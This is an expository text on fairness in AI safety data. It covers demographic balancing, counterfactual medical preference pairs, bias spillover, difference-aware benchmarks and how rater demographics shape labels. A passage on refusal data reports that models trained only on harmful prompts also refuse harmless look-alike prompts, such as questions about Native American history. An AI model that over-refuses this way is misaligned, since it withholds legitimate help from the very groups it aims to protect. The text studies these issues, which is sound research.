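Safety data can leave out groups of people as well as types of attack, and an average score hides either gap. Developers of fairness data therefore try to balance their examples across demographic groups. Equal numbers are not enough, because a dataset can mention men and women equally often and still portray the women as incompetent in every story.

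### Frequency, role and context

Fairness data can be balanced by frequency, role and context. Frequency is how often each group appears, and a model has little chance to learn about a group that rarely does. Role is whether a group plays a favorable or unfavorable part. If the thief in the examples is usually an immigrant, a model can lower its loss by naming the immigrant. Context is whether the text gives enough information to identify anyone as the answer. A model can learn to reply "unknown" to everything if the text never does, or to accuse someone every time if it always does.

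Two common definitions of fairness constrain the data in different ways. Demographic parity requires every group to receive a favorable outcome at the same rate. If *A* is a person's group and $\hat{Y}=1$ is a favorable outcome, then for any two groups *a* and *b*

$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=a)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=b)$$

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested for this when they compared how often their models predicted a high income for men and for women. Counterfactual fairness concerns single cases. In the form that language model researchers use, it requires the same answer when only the group in the prompt changes:

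$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x_a)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x_b)\quad\text{for every response } y$$

Here $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the two prompts of a counterfactual pair.

Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity can conflict. Suppose a model screens 100 younger applicants, 60 of whom hold a required licence, and 100 older applicants, 30 of whom hold it. A model that passes everyone with a licence is counterfactually fair, because changing an applicant's age does not change the decision. But it violates demographic parity, because it passes 60% of the younger group and 30% of the older group. Passing 45 from each group would restore parity, but the model would have to reject 15 younger applicants who have a licence and accept 15 older applicants who don't.

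The number of examples needed to balance several attributes together grows quickly. With 2 genders, 5 ethnicities, 4 age bands, 2 polarities (favorable and unfavorable roles) and 2 context types, there are 2 × 5 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 160 combinations, or cells. At 50 examples per cell, the dataset needs 8,000 examples. A third gender category raises this to 240 cells and 12,000 examples, and recording whether the person has a disability doubles both numbers. Balancing each attribute separately takes fewer examples but can leave out some combinations. For example, a dataset can be half women and half men, and half old and half young, but contain no old women.

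A developer could produce the 8,000 examples with less work by writing 200 templates and filling in each one for all 40 demographic combinations, but the dataset would then contain only 200 different situations. Published tests have the same limitation. For example, Wang, Phan and colleagues note in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) that BBQ expands each stereotype into around 175 questions.

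### Groups that the data barely mentions

General-purpose preference datasets are far from balanced. Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, searched three of them for terms such as "transgender" and "non binary". They found 1,043 examples in SHP (drawn from Reddit), 250 in Anthropic's HH, and 12 in OASST (volunteer-written conversations). Li and colleagues trained on about 100,000 records from HH, so at most one HH record in 400 contains such a term. The true counts may be somewhat higher, because a literal search for "non binary" and "transwoman" would miss "nonbinary" and "trans woman".

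How these groups appear in the data may be a bigger problem than how often they appear. The SHP examples include arguments about transgender athletes, and some HH examples contain insults or sexual material so that the assistant can demonstrate a refusal. SFT uses only the chosen replies, so Ovalle and colleagues suspect that it can teach a model the stigma along with the refusal.

They tested 16 published models, made from four base models and the three datasets. The prompts introduced a person by gender identity ("Alex is genderfluid and"), and a classifier judged whether the model's continuation portrayed the person negatively. The table gives the share of negative continuations for transgender and nonbinary people minus the share for other men and women, in percentage points.

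| Base model | No fine-tuning | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

DPO alone narrowed the gap in the Pythia models, hardly changed it in Llama 7B and widened it in Llama 13B. SFT followed by DPO widened it in three of the four models. This is further evidence that SFT needs attention, but it does not show that rare mentions caused the harm, because no model was trained on a balanced version of the data. The classifier also counts descriptions of hardship as negative, although a text can describe discrimination without approving of it. For example, it flagged a continuation about a bigender person who fears being fired.

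A second test used the gain from the DPO loss, which measures how much more probable a response has become relative to the reference model. Ovalle and colleagues compared this gain within 15,600 pairs of stigmatizing sentences that differed only in the group they named. In Llama 13B after SFT and DPO, the sentence about a transgender or nonbinary group had gained more in 92% of pairs, whereas the figure for a model with no preference would be 50%. Neutral sentences would have been a useful control, because training might simply have made the word "transgender" more probable in any sentence.

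### Refusals that protect some groups more than others

A developer can also balance the test prompts, which makes unequal protection easier to see. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) introduces MiJaBench, a set of 43,961 jailbreak prompts that ask for hate speech against 16 groups in English or Portuguese. Each group has between 1,996 and 2,000 prompts per language. Among the 14 models tested, a single model's refusal rate differed by up to 42 percentage points between groups.

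In English, the models on average refused attacks on Black people 12.3 points more often than attacks in general, and attacks on people with disabilities 8.1 points less often. The order of the groups was similar in Portuguese, though the gaps were less than half as large. The models also refused attacks on Mexicans much more often than attacks on Chinese people, although both are common targets of xenophobia.

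Larger models were not fairer. The overall refusal rate rose from 2% for the smallest Qwen3 model tested (1.7 billion parameters) to 16% for the largest (32 billion). The largest model refused 31% of attacks on Black people, but only 7% of those on people with mental disabilities and 8% of those on people with physical disabilities. The smallest model was more equal mainly because it refused so few attacks on any group, so a fairness comparison needs both the gap between groups and the overall refusal rate.

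Brito and colleagues blame alignment data that concentrates on groups prominent in American public debate. This is plausible, but they infer it from the models' behavior, not from the data. The comparison between groups is also inexact because the prompts for each group began from different hateful texts. MiJaBench balances how often each group appears, but its prompts are not counterfactual pairs, and some groups may have received subtler texts that are harder to recognize as hateful.

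Training on data about some demographic groups may also protect groups missing from the dataset. Brito and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on preference pairs. The rejected response in each pair was the model's own harmful answer, and the chosen response was a refusal written by Gemini. They left out all prompts about Native Americans, but the model's refusal rate on those prompts still rose from 32% to 73%.

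Neither the training set nor the test set included harmless prompts. Models trained only on harmful prompts tend to also refuse harmless prompts that resemble them, as Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B did. The 73% may therefore partly reflect a habit of refusing anything that mentions a minority in a certain tone. A model that refuses to discuss Native American history also fails Native Americans. Balanced refusal data needs both prompts that attack each group and harmless prompts that resemble them.

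### Counterfactual pairs in medicine

Counterfactual pairs balance the groups within each situation, because the same text appears with different people in it. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, made preference data from medical questions in this way:

1. Take a question that contains no demographic details about the patient, and check that such details should not change the answer. Race should not affect pain treatment, but a question about complications in pregnancy cannot be about a man.
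2. Draw a gender, race or ethnicity at random from a fixed list, and have a teacher model (Google's Gemini) write it into the question. The random draw keeps the teacher's own biases out of the choice.
3. Ask the teacher the original question and keep its answer as a reference.
4. Ask the target model the altered question twice.
5. Convert all three answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compute how similar each of the target model's answers is to the reference.
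6. Mark the more similar answer as chosen and the other as rejected.

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *u* and *v*:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

If the two answers score 0.92 and 0.81, the first becomes the chosen response. About 1,500 questions went through this procedure. Poulain and colleagues then trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model:

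$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

Dividing by |*y*|, the response's length in tokens, keeps a long response from scoring badly just because it is long. The constant γ sets how much higher the chosen response should score than the rejected one.

Both responses come from the target model, so style reveals little about which one is chosen. But the label measures closeness to the reference rather than fairness, and Poulain and colleagues acknowledge that both answers may be fair, or both unfair. No pair directly compares two groups. Instead, the method pulls the answers for every group toward one reference. If Gemini answers a question that gives no patient details as though the patient were a white man, the answers for every group move toward the one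 for a white man.

The target models were two general and two medical models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For yes-or-no decisions, the test measured the largest difference between any two groups in the probability of an outcome such as denying pain relief. Before training, the medical model OpenBioLLM showed differences of more than 15 percentage points on 6 of 10 questions about medical imaging, and as much as 35 points on one. Training reduced the average difference for every model, and accuracy on 500 biomedical questions did not fall much.

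The method worked almost as well when each target model was its own teacher. This version closely resembles consistency training, because the model's answer to the plain question is the standard for its answer to the altered one. A common reference therefore seems more important than a strong teacher.

The comparison was with models that had received no extra training, so another explanation is possible. Training might have made a model more likely to recommend pain relief for patients in general, without teaching it to treat groups alike. If its probabilities of refusing relief to two groups fell from 30% and 50% to 2% and 4%, for example, the gap would shrink from 20 points to 2. A comparison with models trained on the same questions without demographic details would have tested this.

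### Bias spillover from gender to other attributes

Many fairness datasets, including GenderAlign, target only gender. Training a model on one attribute can change its bias on other attributes, an effect called bias spillover. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) tested for this effect in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* by training on part of BBQ.

BBQ suits this purpose because it already balances role and context. One of its texts describes parents choosing between two preschools, one with a male teacher and one with a female teacher. The ambiguous version gives no further information, so the right answer to "Who is a good preschool teacher?" is that nobody can tell. The disambiguated version adds that the man has more experience and the woman has bad reviews, which makes him the right answer. Each version also comes with the negative question, "Who is a bad preschool teacher?"

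Paraschou and colleagues started with BBQ's 5,672 questions about gender and set aside 864 about transgender people as a separate test. They split the other 4,808 into a training set of 3,847 (about 80%) and a test set of 961 (20%), using stratification to keep the proportions of chosen categories the same in both. Half the questions in each set were ambiguous. In the 961-question test set, they also balanced the polarity of the questions, the gender that the stereotype targets, and the gender of the right answer.

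For DPO, each three-option training question became two preference pairs, one for each wrong option, with the right option as the chosen response and the wrong option as the rejected one. The 3,847 questions produced 7,694 pairs.

Converting the questions into preference pairs upset part of the balance. Each ambiguous question yields two pairs in which "unknown" is preferred to a person. Each disambiguated question yields one pair in which the right person is preferred to "unknown" and another in which the right person is preferred to the wrong one. So "unknown" is the chosen response in 3,848 pairs and the rejected one in only 1,923. A model that always preferred "unknown" would be right in two thirds of the pairs that contain it. The developer could correct this by giving those 1,923 pairs double weight.

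The target models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all from 2023 or 2024. After one pass through the pairs, accuracy had risen for every model on every attribute in BBQ, including race, religion and age, which were not in the training data. Looked at this way, training on gender alone seemed to help everyone. Accuracy on questions about physical appearance tells a different story once the two types of context are separated:

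| Target model | Ambiguous | Disambiguated | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% | 68.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% | 62.8% → 65.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% | 77.5% → 80.7% |

Half of the questions are ambiguous and half are disambiguated, so the overall change is close to the average of the changes on each half. Llama lost 14.3 points on ambiguous questions and gained 20.3 on disambiguated ones, for an overall gain of about 3 points. Paraschou and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, but in that paradox the overall trend is the reverse of the trend in every subgroup, and here the two subgroups moved in opposite directions.

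The most likely explanation is that the models became more willing to name a person. Before training, they often answered "unknown" even when the text contained the answer. Training corrected that for all attributes. For gender, the models also learned when "unknown" was the right answer, and their accuracy on ambiguous questions rose. For physical appearance, they seem to have become more willing to name a person without learning when to answer "unknown". Llama had smaller accuracy losses on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation (5.6 points) and disability (4.0 points).

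An accuracy score can't show whether these errors were stereotyped, because naming either person in an ambiguous question counts as wrong, whether or not that person fits the stereotype. BBQ has a separate bias score that measures this, but Paraschou and colleagues did not report it. They measured a loss of caution that could produce more stereotyping, but not whether stereotyping increased.

Some of the figures also need correction. Before training, Mistral gave no usable answer to 7% of the questions about physical appearance, and the accuracy figures exclude those questions. If they are counted as errors, its drop in accuracy on ambiguous questions shrinks from 11.0 to 7.6 points. Two of Qwen's figures for ambiguous questions look like copying errors because they don't match the published totals, which imply that its accuracy on sexual orientation fell by about 0.2 points instead of 2.1.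 The figures for physical appearance do match the totals.

### Learning the format instead of fairness

Paraschou and colleagues name as a limitation that they trained and tested the models on the same benchmark, in the same format. The broad gains may show only that the models got better at BBQ's kind of question. Many of the held-out gender questions are also likely to be variants of training questions, because the split balanced context and polarity but did not keep all versions of a stereotype on the same side. Training a comparison model on similar reading questions with no demographic content would have shown how much of the change came from the format.

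Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) show in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* how strongly question format can affect fairness scores. They gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same fairness questions in 22 formats, which differed in how they listed the options and in whether the model had to give its answer before or after its reasons. For the typical model and category, format explained 61% of the variation in BBQ's bias score on ambiguous questions and 55% on disambiguated ones. The rest came from chance differences between repeated runs, so these percentages don't show how format effects compare with real differences between models. However, changing the format also changed how the models ranked.

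For GLM 4.7 Flash, an open model, changing only the format moved the bias score for physical appearance on disambiguated questions between about 0 and 0.12 (on a scale from −1 to 1). A small change like Qwen's 2.4-point loss of accuracy is therefore hard to interpret from a single format. A developer who trains on BBQ should vary the answer format in the training data and test on a different dataset, because BBQ is no longer a valid test of gender bias for a model trained on it.

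### Spillover or general damage?

The broadest search for spillover, in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025), applied four debiasing methods to ten models, targeting race, gender, religion or profession in each of its 160 runs. The methods do not involve training data in the usual sense. Two remove a "bias direction" from the model's activations, one adds an instruction to the prompt, and one edits a few of the model's weights.

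Their main measure combines coherence with freedom from stereotypes. The language modeling score (LMS) is how often the model prefers a sensible sentence to an unrelated one. The stereotype score (SS) is how often it prefers the stereotyped sentence to its opposite, with 50% as the ideal. The combined score is

$$\text{ICAT}=\text{LMS}\times\frac{\min(\text{SS},\,100-\text{SS})}{50}$$

A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 scores 90 × 40/50 = 72. If debiasing lowers the SS to 55 but also lowers the LMS to 80, the score is still 72.

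The score for the targeted attribute improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases, and scores for the other attributes worsened significantly in 31.5%. The targeted attribute often did not improve, so the results only partly fit the title's suggestion that one group gains at another's expense. Methods aimed at profession lowered the profession score by an average of 3.2 points, and methods aimed at race lowered the race score by 1.7. Much of the effect looks like general damage to small models. The religion test has only 78 items, so a few changed answers can noticeably shift its score.

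Chand and colleagues attribute spillover to shared representations of concepts such as religion and ethnicity inside the models. This could also apply to preference training, and it would explain why gender data affects answers about physical appearance. Neither study tested whether balancing all attributes in one dataset prevents spillover. Developers can at least test models on every attribute and score ambiguous and disambiguated questions separately.

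### Identical treatment and real differences

Counterfactual pairs are based on the idea that a fair model treats groups identically. This is a reasonable default because it guards against arbitrary discrimination and is easy to apply at scale, since a program can swap the group and check whether the answer changes. The developer also doesn't have to decide which differences between groups are legitimate. Wang and colleagues criticize the approach but note that American law has recently moved toward it. They also concede that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination and makes group differences look fixed and natural.

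Wang and colleagues object to treating all groups identically, because some questions have different correct answers for different groups. The United States military draft applies only to men. A shop that bans headwear may turn away an applicant over a baseball cap but generally has to accommodate a hijab. A model that gives the same answer for both groups in such cases is wrong, and fairness tests rarely catch this. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 reward identical treatment.

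One fairness dataset has eight sets of 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions in each set, the demographic groups differ in a relevant way, and in the other half they do not. Four sets are descriptive, with answers based on law or statistics. The other four are normative, with answers that depend on values, such as whether employers should make a special effort to recruit Black management analysts.

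Two scores go with the questions. Let *A* be the number of correct answers to the 1,000 questions where the groups differ, and let *W* be the number of times the model wrongly distinguishes between groups on the other 1,000. Then

$$\text{DiffAware}=\frac{A}{1000},\qquad \text{CtxtAware}=\frac{A}{A+W}$$

A model with *A* = 600 and *W* = 200 has a DiffAware of 0.6 and a CtxtAware of 0.75. A model that always treats groups the same has a DiffAware of 0. A model that always distinguishes between them can reach a DiffAware of 1, but its CtxtAware then cannot exceed 0.5.

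Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o were almost perfect on older fairness tests but rarely scored above 0.75 on either DiffAware or CtxtAware. More capable models had higher CtxtAware but not higher DiffAware. Prompts that told a model to be unbiased usually lowered DiffAware. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither gender was. Prompts that encouraged recognizing differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware, so a general instruction in either direction reduces some errors but adds others.

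Ignoring a group can also allow stereotyped answers. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment training. Alignment cut the share of biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1% when they asked directly whether Black people are associated with guns, guilt or unpleasant words. But it raised the share from 64.1% to 91.4% when they asked the model to pair the words "black" and "white" with such words. On the pairing task, 50% would mean no preference.

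The aligned model seems to have treated "black" and "white" as colors. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced these words, the biased share was only 38.5%, and internal measurements of the smaller 8B version also suggested that it treated the words as colors. Sun and colleagues argue that the model's safeguards respond only when it recognizes that the subject is race. They count associations with the colors as racial stereotypes because a reader could plausibly take them that way. A skeptic could disagree, so their conclusion that alignment increased racial bias depends partly on that choice.

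To reduce this bias, they wrote 431 prompts that used "black" and "white" ambiguously, such as a question about equal consideration at work, and responses that treated the words as referring to race. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on these examples lowered the biased share in the word-pairing test from 97.3% to about 42%. Bias on BBQ's questions about Black and white people also fell, from 46.5% to 26.4% in the best version.

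After training that changed all the model's layers, or only the late ones, the model failed to give a clear answer in about 17% of cases, even when the text settled the question. The rate was 3.7% when only early layers changed and 0.7% before training. A model could also learn from the demonstrations to assert disparities whenever race comes up. One response states as fact that employers apply workplace ethics policies differently to Black and white employees, although the question gives no evidence about any workplace.

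More recently, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggested in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models may recognize relevant differences better than their answers indicate. They proposed that models default to equal treatment because it is easier than working out whether a difference matters and what follows from it. In their method, the model first decides whether the situation calls for equal or different treatment, then uses that decision to answer the question. Across ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, and the four normative sets, this method gave the highest DiffAware in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and set.

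A higher DiffAware score alone doesn't show that the models became more discerning, because a model can raise it by distinguishing between groups more often in every context. The second step also has its own problems, since the final answers did not always improve, and sometimes got worse, when Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct decision for the first step. Still, the procedure would be easy to turn into demonstrations that put reasoning about whether group membership is relevant before the answer, much as Yang and colleagues put safety reasoning before refusals.

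A developer who wants both kinds of fairness can include matched examples, as in the remedy for over-refusal. For each question where the groups should get the same answer, the dataset would contain a similar one where the answers should differ. None of these studies trained a model on such a dataset, and Wang and colleagues intend their questions only for testing, so how well this would work is unknown.

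Labels for the descriptive half would be fairly uncontroversial, since whether the draft law covers women is a matter of fact. The normative half is harder to label. Wang and colleagues label a special effort to recruit an underrepresented group as the right answer, but accept that other people may prefer different values. Someone who opposes affirmative action would mark the same response as rejected.

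## Whose judgments decide the labels

Raters often disagree about whether a text is toxic or biased, so its label depends on who the raters are and on the rule for combining their answers.

Suppose ten people judge whether a text is toxic. Eight belong to group A, and one of them says it is. Two belong to group B, and both say it is. That makes three votes out of ten, so a majority vote passes the text. With five raters from each group and the same rates, the expected share of "toxic" votes is

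$$\frac{5\times\tfrac{1}{8}+5\times 1}{10}\approx 0.56$$

and the text fails. The 56% is an average over many possible panels. In about half of them, none of the five raters from group A objects, the vote splits five to five, and the outcome depends on how the developer breaks ties.

The merging rule matters as much as the panel. These are the labels that common rules give for the original ten votes:

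| Rule | Label |
| --- | --- |
| Majority vote | Not toxic |
| One rater picked at random | Toxic, with a probability of 30% |
| Full consensus | None, so the text drops out of the dataset |
| Soft label (the share of raters who said "toxic") | 0.30 |
| Soft label with equal weight for each group | 0.56 |

No rule for weighting raters is neutral. If group B makes up 2% of the population and group A the other 98%, giving the groups equal weight makes each member of B count 49 times as much as a member of A. That may be reasonable if the text insults group B, but it is harder to justify if the text concerns neither group. Balancing the raters is also separate from balancing the groups that the prompts mention.

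### Training on feedback from different groups

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how both choices affect a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. An uncensored model generated the responses, sometimes with instructions to answer as, for example, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and their scores differed in 85% of cases, though this figure counts even "agree" and "strongly agree" as different.

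Some of the disagreement was associated with raters' demographics. Ali and colleagues write that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, but the 18% is a difference in odds (an odds ratio of 0.82). If 50% of women agree that a response is toxic, this ratio means that about 45% of comparable men do. The odds of rating a response as emotionally aware were 1.44 times as high for Black participants as for White ones, and 1.27 times as high for conservatives as for liberals. (The abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives, which is the figure for sensitivity.) Neither race nor politics had a significant effect on toxicity ratings.

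Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. They did this with seven models: Wizard-Vicuna-7B, WizardVicuna-3B, Guanaco-3B, Llama-3-8B-Lexi, Llama-3.2-1B, a 3B reasoning version of Llama 3.2, and Qwen3-14B. All seven were uncensored versions or had been edited to remove their tendency to refuse. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' responses from 0 to 1.

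| Feedback compared | Quality scored | Average difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences are statistically significant, so the choice of raters did affect the models, but only slightly. The groups disagreed about what counts as emotionally aware, and GPT-4o-mini scored the models' responses. If its scores are closer to the judgments of liberal and White raters, models trained on those raters' feedback will score higher, so the last two rows do not show that their feedback is better. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 85% of 50 responses, but that check has the same problem unless the experts represent all the groups.

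### Rating scales and merging rules

The format of the labels had larger effects. In the next comparison, all models trained on toxicity ratings from the whole pool of participants, and the figures show the change in toxicity from the untrained models:

| Scale | Merging rule | Change in toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five points | Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Three points | Keep every rating | −0.225 |
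| Two points | Keep every rating | −0.198 |
| Five points | Average | −0.229 |
| Five points | Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Five points | One rater per response | −0.146 |
| Five points | Full consensus only | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity 22% more than training on two-point ratings. All raters used the five-point scale, and the researchers converted their ratings to the shorter scales. They dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version, which left it with less data. Raters might also have answered differently if asked to choose between two options.

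Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. The table supports a narrower conclusion, because averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it also reduces them to a single label per response. Majority voting worked about as well as picking one rater, probably because two or three people using a five-point scale often all give different scores. The study broke those ties at random, which amounts to picking one rater. A majority of ten raters might do much better. Requiring full consensus may have done poorly mostly for lack of data, since all raters agreed on only about 260 of the 1,761 responses.

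These figures also measure only toxicity, as rated by GPT-4o-mini, and a less toxic model does not necessarily represent minority views better. All seven models started without safeguards, so the effects could be much smaller on a model that already produces little toxic text.

A last experiment trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, using either DPO or group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while the changes with GRPO were 0.020 and 0.029. DPO on the toxicity ratings alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, so adding emotional awareness as a goal made the reduction in toxicity smaller.

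### Members and non-members of the group discussed

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) chose raters for *ModelCitizens* according to the group each post was about. The dataset has 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. The posts come from a collection of machine-written statements about minorities, and GPT-4o added a comment before and after 4,302 of them to imitate an online discussion. Six people rated each post, three from the group it discussed and three from outside it, for a total of about 40,000 ratings.

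Members and non-members disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Overall, non-members called posts toxic more often than members did, especially posts about women and about LGBTQ+, Jewish and Black people. The exception was posts about Asian people, where non-members more often missed harm that members saw. All raters had to judge whether a post would be toxic to the group in question, so non-members were guessing how other people would react.

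Some of the 27.5% is due to chance. If 30% of a group considers a post toxic, two panels of three people from that group will reach different majorities about a third of the time. Suvarna and colleagues did not compare two panels from the same group, so the size of the real difference between members and non-members is unclear, but their statistical test shows that the two groups' ratings differed overall.

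Suvarna and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to classify posts as toxic or not, and tested it on 669 new posts, counting the members' labels as correct. Accuracy was 64.3% before training, 72.3% after training on outsiders' labels, 74.9% after training on the majority vote of all six raters, and 75.2% after training on members' labels. They recommend members' labels as the standard, but the advantage over the majority vote is only 0.3 points, or two posts, and most of the improvement came from training on human labels of any kind. The case for recruiting members is that they know best what insults them, and it doesn't depend on this small gain.

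The result is a classifier, a type of model that developers use to label and filter training data. OpenAI's moderation tool agreed with members of these groups on only 63.6% of the same test posts, so a dataset that relies on it may label many harmless remarks about the groups as toxic, or toxic ones as harmless.

### Can a model stand in for a group's raters?

Recruiting enough people from every group is expensive, so developers are tempted to ask a model how a group would judge a text. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, argue that this can be more accurate than asking a few people from the group. The quantity they want to estimate is the share *p* of a group that would call a text toxic. With *k* randomly chosen members who answer yes or no, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*. A model's squared error is its bias squared plus its variance, so the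 model wins if

$$\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}<\frac{p(1-p)}{k}$$

If 30% of a group would call a text toxic and a model always answers 50%, the model is off by 20 percentage points, a squared error of 0.04. The expected squared error of the human average is 0.21 with one rater, 0.042 with five, and 0.035 with six. The model is therefore more accurate than a panel of five but less accurate than a panel of six. Adding raters reduces the error of the human average, but asking the same model again does not reduce its bias.

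Amin and colleagues tested how well language models could predict different groups' ratings of 120 online comments, using ratings from at least 50 members of each group as the reference. One estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct human ratings. Models were also more accurate than people who had to estimate a group's opinion, even when those people belonged to the group. Letting the models reason first could make their estimates less accurate, apparently because they began to apply a general definition of toxicity instead of predicting what people would say.

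The comparison with people covered women, men and nonbinary people. Amin and colleagues expect models to do worse for small groups and for combinations of identities, whose members are the hardest raters for developers to recruit. They also accept that some decisions need the participation of the people affected, however accurate a model's guess is.

Asking a model to answer *as* a member of a group is riskier than asking it to estimate the group's average. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this kind of demographic prompting on 23 open models used to judge offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. It compared the probabilities each model assigned to the points on a five-point scale with each group's actual ratings. When the prompt included no demographic profile, every instruction-tuned model was closer to White raters than to Black or Asian raters, and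 closer to college graduates than to people with less education.

Adding a profile did not fix this. When instruction-tuned models rated offensiveness, telling them to answer as a Black person moved their ratings further from those of Black raters. On average, the gap grew by the equivalent of shifting 30% of the probability by one point on the scale. The models had exaggerated a real difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored texts 0.052 above the overall average, but the profile raised the models' scores by 0.080. Women's scores were almost the same as the average, yet a female profile raised the models' scores by 0.039.

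Models without instruction tuning moved closer to every group when given its profile, so Occhipinti and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may cause the problem. They describe profiles as helping instruction-tuned models with majority groups and hurting them with minorities, but the fit is imperfect. Profiles also helped with people who had only a high school education and hurt with people who had graduate degrees.

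Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, are more optimistic, concluding that models do not substantially underrepresent particular groups. They compared labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash with individual human ratings in four datasets. The probability of a model agreeing with one demographic group over another stayed between 0.46 and 0.55, and the favored group changed from dataset to dataset. Disagreement among the human raters predicted a model's agreement with them far better than their demographics did.

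Their method put all non-white raters into one category, which could have hidden some differences. In the politeness data that both studies used, Occhipinti and colleagues found that Black raters scored emails 0.028 above the average and Asian raters 0.027 below it. These differences largely cancel when the groups are combined. The gaps are still modest in both studies, so a model's default labels are probably a tolerable substitute for those of a small general panel. They are a poor substitute for the labels of a particular group, and giving the model a demographic profile can make them worse.

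The labels also depend on which model assigns them. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of model annotators gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of the examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset.

### Differences between groups and between individuals

A group average says little about any one member if the members disagree among themselves. The total variance of the ratings for a text is the sum of two parts:

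$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid G]\big)}_{\text{between groups}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid G)\big]}_{\text{within groups}}$$

*Y* is a person's verdict (1 for toxic, 0 for not toxic) and *G* is their group. In the opening example, with rates of 12.5% and 100% and groups of equal size, the difference between groups accounts for 78% of the variance in verdicts. For the gender gap that Ali and colleagues measured, with rates of 50% and 45%, it accounts for about 0.25%, so nearly all the disagreement is within each gender. Agreement among their raters within each group was indeed low, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

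In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model can learn from rater demographics. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings, using about 147,000 ratings from 2,614 people on five tasks, including offensiveness and the safety of chatbot conversations. Adding each rater's age, gender, race and education to the input improved the predictions a little. Adding a unique rater ID improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID did not improve them substantially further.

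Demographics were almost no help in predicting the ratings of people who had not appeared in training. The earlier gain had come mainly from raters whose unique combination of attributes identified them individually, so the model had learned how particular people rate and little about how groups do. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, also found that demographics may add little to what raters reveal in a survey.

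Labels can differ between demographic groups of raters. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that raters' ethnicity and gender consistently explained part of the polarization in toxicity and hate speech labels. The size of the effect also depends on the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a strong demographic signal in toxicity ratings but a weak one in ratings of conversational safety. Even a consistent group effect can be too small to predict how an individual rater will label an example.

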